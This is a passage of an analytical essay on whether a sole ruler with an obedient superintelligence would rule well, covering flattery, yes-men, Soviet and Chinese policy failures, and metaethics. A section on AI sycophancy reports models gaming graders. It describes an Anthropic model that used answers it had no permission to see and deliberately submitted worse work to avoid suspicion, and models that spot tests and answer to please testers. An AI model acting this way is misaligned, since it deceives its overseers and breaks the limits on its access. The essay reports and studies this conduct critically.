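Whether a 6 per cent chance of a cruel ruler is a good gamble depends on how bad cruel rule would be. Suppose a humane world has a value of 1, a cruel one has a value of -*V*, and *p* is the chance of cruelty. The gamble has a negative expected value when *V* is greater than (1 - *p*)/*p*. At a 10 per cent chance of cruelty, the gamble is a bad one if the cruel world is more than 9 times as bad as the humane one is good. The threshold rises to about 16 times at 6 per cent and 99 times at 1 per cent.

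Many people would refuse a day of torture even in return for sixteen pleasant days. A sadist with an obedient superintelligence could do far worse than any past tyrant, because he could keep his victims alive indefinitely and create new ones. So even a 1 per cent chance of a sadistic ruler could outweigh all the good that the other possible rulers would do. People who think a flourishing future would be as good as the worst one would be bad will judge the gamble much more favourably.

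Having one permanent ruler does not raise the average number of years people spend under cruel rule, but it removes their chance to make changes after a cruel reign. Suppose thirty rulers each govern for ten years, and each has a 6 per cent chance of being cruel. On average, 18 of the 300 years will be cruel. A single ruler who governs for all 300 years gives the same average, since there is a 6 per cent chance that every year will be cruel. But when rulers are replaced, people who survive a cruel one can change the law, watch the next one more closely, or stop having absolute rulers at all.

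Sharing control would reduce the risk. If three people decided by majority vote, and each independently had a 6 per cent chance of being cruel, the chance of a cruel majority would be about 1 per cent. The chance is likely to be higher for three people who had seized power together, because they would probably have chosen one another, and a cruel man is unlikely to pick partners who would outvote him.

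## How do flattery and isolation affect rulers, and would AI advisers help?

A ruler who wishes his subjects well can still do them great harm if he doesn't know what is happening to them. Herd thinks bad information caused many of the deaths under past dictators, perhaps a large majority, and that an obedient superintelligence would solve this problem. For that to work, the AI must find out the truth and tell the ruler, and he must take it seriously, but superior intelligence guarantees only that the AI can find it out.

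### Why people lie to rulers

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) argues that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really adore him. He gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

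The *dictator's dilemma* is that frightening people makes a ruler stronger but also more ignorant. The more people fear him, the less willing they are to tell him things he won't like. He then knows less about how many of them want him gone, which gives him more reason to be afraid.

A simple calculation shows how fear destroys information. Suppose a ruler starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that his people support him. If they do, they cheer his speeches. If they don't, they cheer anyway with probability *q*, which rises as he becomes more frightening. When he hears cheering, the chance that they support him is

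0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*q*).

| Chance that a hostile crowd cheers | Chance of real support, given cheering |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 40% |

In the last row, the cheering tells him nothing that he didn't already believe.

This calculation follows a model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), which adds an opposition that hears the same cheers. When the ruler isn't very repressive, the opposition believes the cheers and leaves him alone. When he is extremely repressive, nobody believes them, so he always keeps his security forces ready. At levels of repression in between, an unpopular ruler may gamble that the cheers are sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting the crowd to support him. People jeered,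 and he and his wife were dead within four days.

Nobody could overthrow a sole ruler, so his ignorance would endanger only his subjects. They would have as much reason to fear him as Romanians had to fear Ceaușescu, and he would have less reason to find out what they thought. He could have the AI listen to their private conversations, which would tell him far more than a cheering crowd. But people who know that the ruler is listening may stop speaking freely even at home, and they would lack the freedom that good rule requires.

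### How yes-men are made

Advisers may also tell a ruler what he already thinks even when they don't fear him. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) shows how ordinary rewards can produce this behaviour. Suppose a ruler has a rough estimate of the size of the harvest and pays an official to make a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the ruler can judge the official's work only by comparing it with his own estimate, so he pays more when the two are close.

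If the official has no idea what the ruler thinks, his best strategy is to measure the fields carefully and report what he finds, since an accurate figure is the one most likely to match. But if he picks up hints about the ruler's opinion, he does better by using them. In a simplified version, he reports

(1 - *w*)*S* + *wH*,

where *S* is the result of his survey, *H* is what he has heard about the ruler's estimate, and *w* is how far he trusts that rumour, from 0 to 1. If his survey shows 200 million tonnes, the ruler is said to believe in 300 million, and *w* is 0.7, he reports 270 million. The ruler then sees that an independent expert nearly agrees with him and becomes more confident in a figure that is badly wrong. The official also learns that gossip about the ruler pays better than visiting farms.

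Economists have proposed ways around this. Prendergast notes that a firm may do better without performance pay, because workers then have no reason to distort their reports. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can in theory secure both hard work and honesty. A ruler who understood the problem could at least keep his opinion to himself until he had heard everyone else's.

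Hanson points out in *Why Yes Men* that bosses often announce their opinions early and let subordinates compare notes, which makes it easy for subordinates to echo them. He suggests that some bosses want to display dominance, while others have superiors of their own and would look foolish if their staff disagreed with them. A sole ruler would have no superior to impress, so he would have less reason to avoid disagreement, but he might still enjoy displaying dominance.

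An adviser who wants almost exactly what the ruler wants may also give distorted advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can also reject them all. For example, a minister may know that a dam would do the most good, but expect the ruler to doubt it and build nothing. The minister may then recommend a bridge, which seems more certain to be worthwhile and which the ruler is more likely to approve, even though both of them would be better off with the dam.

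### The Ryazan meat fraud

In May 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised that his country would soon catch up with the United States in meat and milk production per person. His economists had calculated that catching up in meat would take until 1975, and he mocked them in the speech. Alexei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, then made the kind of promise Khrushchev wanted. He pledged to deliver 150,000 tonnes of meat to the state in 1959, about three times the previous year's figure. Agricultural officials at party headquarters objected, but Khrushchev insisted that the newspaper *Pravda* publish the pledge.

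To meet the target, Ryazan's farms slaughtered their young animals and then their dairy cows and breeding stock. Officials took cattle from villagers and bought meat in neighbouring regions with money meant for other things. In December 1959 Larionov announced success, received one of the country's highest honours, and promised 180,000 tonnes for the next year. Ryazan delivered only about 30,000, because its farms had killed so many of the animals they needed. Larionov killed himself in the autumn of 1960.

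Herd uses this case to show how lies and poor forecasts ruin rulers' plans, and it supports his point fairly well. Khrushchev did want people to have more meat, but the fraud left them with less. An AI that had counted the cattle could have warned him in January 1959 that the pledge would destroy the herd, and told him how to produce more meat.

But Khrushchev had heard from experts that the pledge was unrealistic, and he sided with the man who told him otherwise. He may have thought the experts were too cautious, as Soviet officials often were. An AI that had been right about every harvest for ten years would be much harder to dismiss.

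### The Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The party merged farms into enormous communes and sent millions of peasants to make steel in backyard furnaces, so some of the crops rotted in the fields. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The party had punished hundreds of thousands of critics the year before, so few people wanted to be known as doubters. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million.

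The false reports were deadly because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. If a village grew 100 tonnes, reported 200 and had to hand over a quarter of what it reported, it lost half its grain. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state collected about 40 per cent of it and exported more than 4 million tonnes. The famine lasted until about 1961, and most estimates of the deaths lie between 15 and 45 million.

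An honest AI would have made a huge difference in 1958, when Mao did not know that his figures were false. But by the spring of 1959 he was complaining about them and urging officials to follow the example of Hai Rui, a sixteenth-century official who went to prison for criticising his emperor.

In July 1959 Chinese Communist Party leaders met at Lushan, partly to correct the excesses of the Great Leap Forward. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had seen the state of the countryside and wrote Mao a private letter. He praised the Leap's achievements before criticising the exaggerated reports and the waste caused by the steel campaign. Mao circulated the letter at the meeting and, a week later, attacked Peng in a speech. Peng lost his post, and the party later punished more than three million people as "right opportunists". Officials became even more afraid to report hunger, the Leap sped up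 again, and most of the famine deaths came after the meeting.

Mao had asked for honest criticism, then punished Peng for giving it. Herd could reply that Mao was afraid because he suspected a plot. Peng commanded the army and had just returned from a trip to the Soviet bloc, and Khrushchev publicly criticised communes during the meeting. A sole ruler would have no reason to fear his defence minister, and an obedient AI would not try to replace him. Mao might well have accepted the same letter from an AI adviser.

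Fear probably wasn't the whole reason, though. In his speech at Lushan, Mao admitted that the steel campaign had caused chaos and that he was responsible. He accepted many of the facts but not the conclusion that his policy was wrong. In late 1960 he learned of mass starvation in Xinyang, a district where perhaps a million people had died, and blamed class enemies who he said had taken over the local party. An honest AI would have told him that his own policy was to blame, but he would still have had to accept it.

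Mao could change his mind when less was at stake. In 1958 he ordered people to wipe out sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, which multiplied once the birds were gone. Scientists explained this, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. This mistake was probably easier to admit because it didn't call his whole plan into question.

### Would a superintelligence flatter by accident?

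Herd accepts that today's AI flatters its users heavily, and he blames how companies train it. He expects the problem to fade as AI improves. He reasons that an AI able to invent new technology and out-plan any army must be very good at telling what is true from what merely sounds right, so one that flattered without knowing it would hardly count as superintelligent. On this view, a ruler would get flattery only if he asked for it. Herd adds that asking an AI to soften its answers would be deliberate and the ruler would remember it, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing.

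This argument shows that a superintelligence could find out the truth, but not that it would tell it, since someone can know the truth and still lie, as a con man does. Whether the AI is candid depends on the goals its training gave it, which intelligence alone doesn't determine. An obedient AI will be candid if its controller intends it to be.

However, an AI that obeys a ruler's intentions can end up flattering him without being asked. Suppose he asks every morning how the provinces are doing and cuts the AI off whenever the news is grim. If the AI is good at working out what he wants, it may start putting the good news first and the rest in an appendix that he doesn't open. He never told it to hide anything, so he has no such order to remember, and nothing the AI tells him is false.

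Even an explicit request for gentler answers may do lasting harm. A ruler who makes one during a bad week early in his rule may still be getting gentler answers centuries later. He may remember the request, but he can't tell from that what he has missed since.

Herd concedes part of this in a footnote. He says that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this could lead them to order the AI to flatter them too. A ruler could also surround himself with human admirers and never ask the AI whether they are right.

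### What researchers have found in current AI

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. The third matters most for a ruler, who may not want to argue about facts but would like to hear that he behaved well.

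Early results, though dated, help to explain where AI sycophancy comes from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found larger language models more likely than smaller ones to repeat the answer a user preferred. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), another team found that asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46 per cent of their answers on average, and Sharma and colleagues traced such changes to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. The same paper warns that scores depend on the test. For example, a model may seem much more or less sycophantic when the user makes an assertion instead of asking a question.

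Training of this kind resembles Prendergast's model. A person who rates an AI's answers can often check them only against his own opinion, so the AI earns higher ratings by matching it. A human official may have only a rough idea of what his boss thinks, but a superintelligence that had talked to the ruler every day for fifty years could predict his opinion almost perfectly, so *w* would be close to 1. If its training had rewarded it for his approval, it might do little more than restate his own views more eloquently.

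#### How flattering AI affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models between March and August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. When users described actions of theirs that could hurt themselves or others, the models that took a clear position approved 47 per cent of the time. Companies have released much better models since, so these rates may no longer hold.

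The researchers also tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that someone had described on a forum, where readers had blamed the writer. They then read an AI's answer that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

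| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

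The AI in the comparison group was critical rather than neutral, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler, not from flattery making them prouder. That would support Herd's case, because it would mean that people listen to an AI that tells them they behaved badly. The experiments also measured people's stated intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they went on to apologise.

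The results on trust are more worrying for a ruler, because participants liked the flattering AI better than the critical one and called it "objective" and "fair" about as often. A ruler might therefore get flattery without ever asking for it. If his engineers offered him ten versions of an adviser and he kept the one that seemed wisest, he could easily choose the most flattering and sincerely believe he had chosen the most honest.

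The version published in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people and finds that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to The Decoder, the effects were no weaker when the AI used a neutral, machine-like tone or when people were told that the answer came from an AI. In the live conversations, the flattering AI also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and said less about that person's point of view. Such an adviser would be especially bad for a ruler, because most of the people a ruler quarrels with can't answer back.

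#### Models that learn to please their grader

Many AI systems now learn by attempting tasks and receiving a score from an automatic grader. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both usually produce the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from its grader from one that tries to do what its developers want. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a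 promise to a supervisor. A model that cares only about what its developers want shouldn't break more promises because it believes graders reward finishing the task.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run without any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
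|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More training widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points, which means the model became much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader's preferences. In its reasoning, the late model sometimes acknowledged the conflict but still followed the grader's preferences. The researchers also compared another OpenAI model with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests for higher scores. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version.

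These were not finished products, and the public version of o3 also had safety training. Pleasing an automatic grader is not quite the same as flattering a person. But if the ruler himself grades his adviser's answers, an AI trained this way would aim for answers that look right to him. This is a problem for Herd's argument that flattery will go away as AI improves, because these models weren't confused about the truth. Højmark and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that gained access to the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one would have looked suspicious.

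Testing might not reveal such an adviser. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes detect a test of this kind and give the answer the testers seem to want. An AI that was honest only when a question looked like a trick could therefore answer all of a ruler's trick questions honestly. The scenario makes the large assumption that somebody has solved this problem before the ruler takes control, and Herd's claim about advice depends on it.

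### Steering a ruler with true statements

Even an AI that never lies or flatters has to decide what to tell the ruler first, what to leave out and which words to use. If he asks whether a religious minority should keep its own schools, the AI could start with the pupils' weak exam results or with the history of governments that took such children from their parents. Both accounts may be accurate, but the one he hears first could easily determine whether he closes the schools or protects them.

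An obedient AI would presumably try to present an issue the way the ruler wants, but what he wants may depend on how the AI has presented things so far. People often answer the same question differently when the facts come in a different order, and an AI that can predict both answers has to choose which one to bring about. Similarly, when the ruler gives an order in a rage that will horrify him the next morning, the AI has to choose between obeying at once and starting to manage him by suggesting that he wait.

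One commenter on the debate between Herd and cousin_it thought the result would depend heavily on the AI's outlook. An AI that favors consistency might point out every time the ruler contradicted himself, and gradually make him care about consistency too. Another might truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he read Confucius, became a Christian, or followed a new ideology that the AI had designed for him. Over centuries, small choices like these could influence a ruler's values more than any argument he remembers hearing.

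An AI adviser could do a lot of good by steering the ruler. If it kept reminding him to consider people on the other side of the world, it might save millions of lives. But much of the credit would then belong to the AI's values, or to those of the people who trained it. Developers might choose an obedient AI because they don't trust themselves to give it the right values. If that AI steered the ruler, its values would still influence his decisions, without anyone having checked them.

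The ruler could ask the AI to present each question in several ways and to tell him when his answer depended on the wording. That would help with obvious cases like the schools, but not with questions the AI never raised. He would also have to put up with hearing that he often has no settled opinion.

### Nobody to disagree with as an equal

Criticism from other people could correct some of this, and Herd expects the ruler to hear plenty. But everyone who criticises a sole ruler depends on him for food, freedom and life. *So you've taken over the world*, an essay addressed to someone who has just gained control of the world with AI, warns that people may be too scared to give him uncomfortable answers. It adds that this also affects how he hears them. He can't tell whether a minister who praises his plan means it, and he may wonder what she is after if she attacks it.

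An honest AI could help here by telling him that the minister is sincere, but it couldn't make her his equal. Friends and colleagues give us information, but they can also refuse to help, walk out, or stay angry until we apologise. A husband may ignore a marriage counsellor who tells him he is selfish, but change if his wife packs a suitcase. The ruler's subjects can't leave, and the AI will never refuse to speak to him. He could therefore show contempt for advice, one of the proposed signs of hubris syndrome, for centuries without losing anything he values.

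Forethought argues that people with power examine their values better when they meet equals who disagree with them, and that someone who seized power alone might end up among yes-men who rely on him completely. It suggests that most of the benefit comes from having between ten and a hundred powerholders instead of one. The benefit depends on the powerholders spending time together rather than withdrawing to their own friends and flattering AIs.

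Unusual moral ideas also need advocates with power. Someone without power who thinks insects matter morally, for example, may not want to annoy the ruler by repeating it, and the ruler may not take her seriously if she does. A powerful person with the same view could use AI to develop the best case for it and make other powerholders listen. Forethought guesses that adding powerholders keeps helping in this way until there are about ten thousand. A single ruler who wanted to hear such arguments could get much of the same benefit by having his AI build the best case for every moral view anyone has held.

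### Ways to get better advice

The simplest remedy is to ask more than one adviser. If a single adviser misses one serious mistake in ten, and three advisers make their errors independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But copies of the same AI will tend to miss the same things. If the developers' training leaves every copy unable to see the same 5 per cent of serious mistakes, adding more copies cannot reduce the share missed below 5 per cent.

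The ruler would struggle to find independent advisers, because no other AI in this scenario comes close to his superintelligence. He could have weaker systems built by different teams check its plans, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. He could also tell one copy of the superintelligence to argue against whatever another proposes, so that it would at least have no reason to agree.

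More advisers also give a ruler more chances to hear what he wants. If each has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a bad plan, and they err independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five will support it. Khrushchev's advisers disagreed with one another, and he listened to Larionov. Several opinions help only if the ruler decides beforehand how he will use them, for example by dropping any plan that most of his advisers oppose.

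*So you've taken over the world* also proposes making some people so secure that the ruler could not destroy them even in a rage. They could then think and say things that others wouldn't dare to. China's emperors had officials whose duty was to criticise them, but an emperor could still jail a critic, as happened to Hai Rui. A sole ruler could do better by ordering the AI to protect certain people and to ignore any later order to harm them. He would also have to guarantee their homes, their families and their access to him, because a critic who is safe from harm can still be isolated.

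The essay's boldest advice is to share power early. On the first day, the ruler should choose a council of people he admires to take charge after a month unless he changes the plan. Within the first month, he should guarantee important rights to people and organisations, and start moving to a form of government that nearly all sensible people could accept. Within the first year, he should give everyone access to superhuman AI advice. This would improve the criticism he hears, because his subjects could check his claims and prepare better arguments against him.

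Sharing power early has risks too. A ruler who gives it away in a hurry may choose the wrong people, and the essay warns against rushing irreversible decisions. His first council would probably consist of admirers and former colleagues, who are likely to share his blind spots. But they would know him well enough to notice if he was changing. Waiting would also give him time to get used to people agreeing with him.

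The ruler has to choose these remedies himself, and some work only if he can't cancel them later. If he can withdraw a critic's protection whenever he likes, she will still be careful about what she says. If Herd is right that secure rulers will rarely bind themselves, they are also unlikely to give anyone permanent protection to criticise them.

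## Would careful reflection lead most people to good values?

Herd predicts that most people would end up near "libertarian utilitarianism" if they had perfect information, sincerely tried to work out what is worth wanting, and acted on the conclusion. Information alone would not be enough. An honest AI could tell a ruler how many people were hungry and why, but someone who knows all the facts can still want bad things. Whether a real ruler would reflect sincerely and act on the result is a separate question.

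*Utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. The libertarian part is a strong preference for letting people run their own lives. Herd uses both terms loosely. He expects the ruler to favour herself heavily and keep a lot of resources for her own projects, but also to value the freedom and wellbeing of all other sentient beings. He thinks ordinary human motives lead to this view once people make them consistent, though he doesn't claim it is the objectively correct morality. He accepts that there would be exceptions, including people who go on wanting others to suffer.

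Wellbeing and freedom can conflict. Suppose a man wants to join a sect that forbids medicine, and the AI predicts that he will die of an infection at forty. A ruler who cared only about wellbeing would stop him, while one who cared only about freedom would let him join. Two rulers could both fit Herd's description and still disagree about millions of such cases. One commenter thought Herd's prediction was far too specific to be likely. That seems right if Herd means a definite theory. If he means only that most people would want others to be well and mostly free, he is predicting little more than that they would rule well.

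### Reasons to expect agreement

Several philosophers have proposed *full-information theories* of value, which define what is good for people by what they would want if they knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts, and any desire that survives is rational. For example, a ruler may hate a minority because his father told him its members poisoned wells. If he kept thinking about the evidence that they never did, his hatred would probably fade.

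Brandt also asked which moral code people would support after this treatment. Part of his answer is that even a selfish person would have reason to support a code that benefits people generally, because he needs one that others will accept. A sole ruler doesn't need anyone else to accept his code, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to him.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) has a similar gap. Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton defines a person's own good as what their fully informed self would want for their actual self, but he defines what is morally right by what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He thinks societies tend to move towards what is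 morally right because groups whose interests are ignored become discontented and cause trouble. A sole ruler wouldn't face that pressure, because discontented groups couldn't cause any trouble that mattered.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when we say there is a moral reason to rescue a drowning child, we mean that all fully rational people would want us to do it. He accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no moral reasons of this kind. He takes some hope from past moral arguments, such as the one over slavery, that ended in wide agreement, but his account gives only modest grounds for expecting fully rational people to agree.

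Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes agree. One cruel person's wishes would have little effect because few others would share them. If a sole ruler reflected alone, the ruler's wishes would not be checked against anyone else's, so this process would not filter out the ones that nobody else shares.

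Readers of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* disagreed about how similar people's wishes would be after careful reflection. One denied that all human values lead to a single end point. Another thought that a Catholic and a utilitarian, who would want very different futures today, might agree after reflection, because this reader considered Catholicism false and expected the Catholic to give it up. Reflection could change any value that rests on a factual mistake in this way, but it is unclear how many of our disagreements rest on such mistakes.

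### A cruel ruler who has made no mistake

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This *coherent Caligula* has all the facts, and his values never conflict. Understanding his victims' pain only helps him hurt them more. If such a person is possible, information and consistency aren't enough to produce good values.

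Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that a cruel ruler like Caligula is less consistent than he looks. She thinks that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, meaning their ability to choose what to pursue, and must then value the same ability in others. Many philosophers doubt the last step. Caligula can value his own ability to choose because it is his, and not care about his victims' ability to choose.

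Sharon Street, a *constructivist*, defends the possibility of such characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any truths about what we should do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, a person's reasons follow from that person's own values, so a fully coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people.

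Street thinks this seems absurd largely because we don't imagine the character properly. Her main example is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical reply to her, describes one version of this man. His preferences change when Tuesday begins, and he bitterly regrets booking an agonising operation for that day, so his earlier selves have to plot to make sure that he turns up. This man is hardly coherent. A coherent one would have to be untroubled even during the operation, and he would be so unlike us that our intuitions about him might not be very reliable.

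Real tyrants usually love somebody, want people to think them just, and remember being afraid. An honest AI could appeal to any of these when helping a tyrant reflect. The coherent Caligula, a tyrant whose values are consistently cruel, has none of them, and there may never have been such a person. This gives some support to Herd, who claims only that careful reflection would lead most people to good values. But a ruler who starts with mixed values could still become a coherent Caligula, because making those values consistent can mean dropping the kind ones.

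Street adds that even if Caligula has reason to torture people, the rest of us have every reason to stop him. That is a good answer in ordinary life, but it doesn't help if Caligula is the sole ruler and nobody else can stop him.

### Would it help if there were moral facts?

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and *anti-realists* deny this. If realism is true, a superintelligence might discover the right morality and explain it to the ruler. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill consider whether most powerful people, in reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this,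 but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't.

Moorhouse and MacAskill base their objection on a distinction between two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to feed the poor and believes that this is best, but would keep feeding them even if she learned that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best and would change course. Only the second would reliably act on what the AI discovered about what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people today are more like the first, because they like a number of things and have little interest in finding out whether they should like something else.

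Moral realism can even widen the gap between morality and motivation. If moral truth doesn't depend on what humans want, it could be very strange. For example, the AI might report that humans should be replaced by creatures capable of much more happiness. A ruler could understand every step of the proof and still not want to act on its conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. *Internalists* think anyone who really believes it must be at least somewhat motivated. *Externalists* think a person can believe it and not care, much as many people believe they should give more to charity and never do. If externalism is true, every ruler in history could have learned the correct morality without any of them acting on it. Internalism offers a little more hope, but a ruler's strong desire to do something may still outweigh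 a slight reluctance to do wrong.

In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the extreme example of Clippy, a system that wants only to make paperclips and would still want this after learning every non-moral fact, however long it reflected. If externalism is true, and knowing what is right doesn't necessarily motivate one to do it, Clippy would keep making paperclips even if it learned the moral facts too.

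One kind of moral realism would make agreement much more likely. On this view, goodness is a property of certain experiences, and anyone who has them can tell that they are good, just as people in agony hardly need an argument that agony is bad. The ruler could then learn what is good by having those experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but don't think anyone should be confident in it. And even if the ruler felt how good bliss was for them, that wouldn't make them care whether other people had it.

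If anti-realism is true, the ruler can discover only what she would come to want. That makes motivation easier, because she would be following her own values. But it removes the main reason to expect two people to reach the same values. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith points out that the inquiry becomes odd if the right answer is wherever it ends. It could end at making as many bricks as possible, and that would then be the right answer.

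The ruler also has to choose how to reflect. When a firm intuition conflicts with a simple principle, she can give up either. She must also decide how much inconsistency she can accept and how much she is willing to change. Two people with the same starting values could make these choices differently and end up with very different values, without either making an error.

Herd's prediction falls between the two extremes, because he expects shared human drives to lead humans to agree with one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this middle position less plausible than it sounds. They think our shared nature is too vague to pick out one best future from the enormous number of possible ones. In their view, either something about the world makes all sorts of minds converge, including AIs and aliens, or there is hardly any convergence at all. This is a strong objection to expecting a near-best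 future, but a much weaker one to predicting good rule, since shared human drives could easily be enough to make most people want others to be healthy and free.

### What today's agreement is worth

People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Two people may argue about assisted dying only because they expect different consequences from legalising it, and an honest AI could settle that. This is some evidence, though not proof, that everyone ultimately wants much the same things.

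Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that careful reflection would lead most people to good values. One reason is that health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with different values can all want them. A monk and a gambler both want to be healthy, but we can infer little from this about what they would do once they had all the health and wealth they could use.

People also have practical reasons to fit in with one another. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the US government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. A sole ruler would feel no such pressure, so she might not share some of the values that people agree on today.

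The history of moral progress suggests that reflection leads people to good values, but this evidence may be weaker than it looks. Over the past few centuries, many countries have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women equal rights. If people did this because they became wiser, a much wiser ruler should go further. However, our own values come from the same history, so we would naturally think it had moved in the right direction. *Convergence and Compromise* quotes Douglas Hofstadter's picture of a friend on a beach at sunset who marvels that the line of glints on the water points straight at him, though it would do so wherever he stood.

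The trend may also have other causes. Liberal countries may have spread their values because they were rich and won wars, or industrial economies may work better when people are free and educated. Countries that get along also gain from trade. None of these causes would affect a ruler who has no rivals and doesn't need workers. The trend itself is also unclear. *Convergence and Compromise* cites Jackson and Medvedev (2024), who found that over forty years views in Western countries had diverged from those in much of Africa and Asia on questions such as divorce, homosexuality and abortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote the paper, had not checked that study themselves.

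Much past moral progress came from people demanding better treatment for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. A ruler with an honest AI could do better by them than past societies have, because the AI could describe what they feel. It would be harder to know how to treat digital workers designed to enjoy serving and never complain. The ruler could learn everything about their state of mind and still not know whether it was wrong to have created them that way.

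#### A walk with no destination

People's values may still seem close because hardly anyone has reflected for long, just as two people who leave the same spot are near each other after walking ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles. *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as a random walk, in which each person's views keep shifting in unpredictable directions. If a typical shift is one unit a year, then after *t* years a person's typical distance from the starting point is √*t*, and the typical distance between two people who started together is √(2*t*). Those distances are 1 and 1.4 after one year, and 20 and 28 after 400 years.

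This shows what would happen if reflection were random, but gives no evidence that it is. Even a weak pull towards some common point would change the result. Suppose people also move 2 per cent of the way back towards that point each year, because certain arguments are good or because humans share basic needs. Their typical distance from it then levels off at about 5 units, and the distance between two people at about 7, however long they reflect.

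So Herd needs some pull toward good values, which nobody has measured, and extra centuries won't make up for its absence. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* also raised the possibility that a dictator's concern for others would repeatedly grow and shrink. Such a ruler would never settle on fixed values, and her subjects' future would depend on how much she cared about others when she made her permanent decisions.

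### Two kind rulers who part company

Two hypothetical rulers each control a different world. Both are kind, well informed, and have thought hard about what makes a life go well. One has concluded that only pleasure matters, and the other that what matters is whether people get what they want. For the first few decades they give nearly identical orders. They cure malaria and cancer, end hunger, and build everyone a decent home, since illness and hunger are unpleasant and nobody wants them.

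After that they have to deal with cases where pleasure and preferences differ.

| Decision | Ruler who values pleasure | Ruler who values satisfied preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to cure malaria | Cure it | Cure it |
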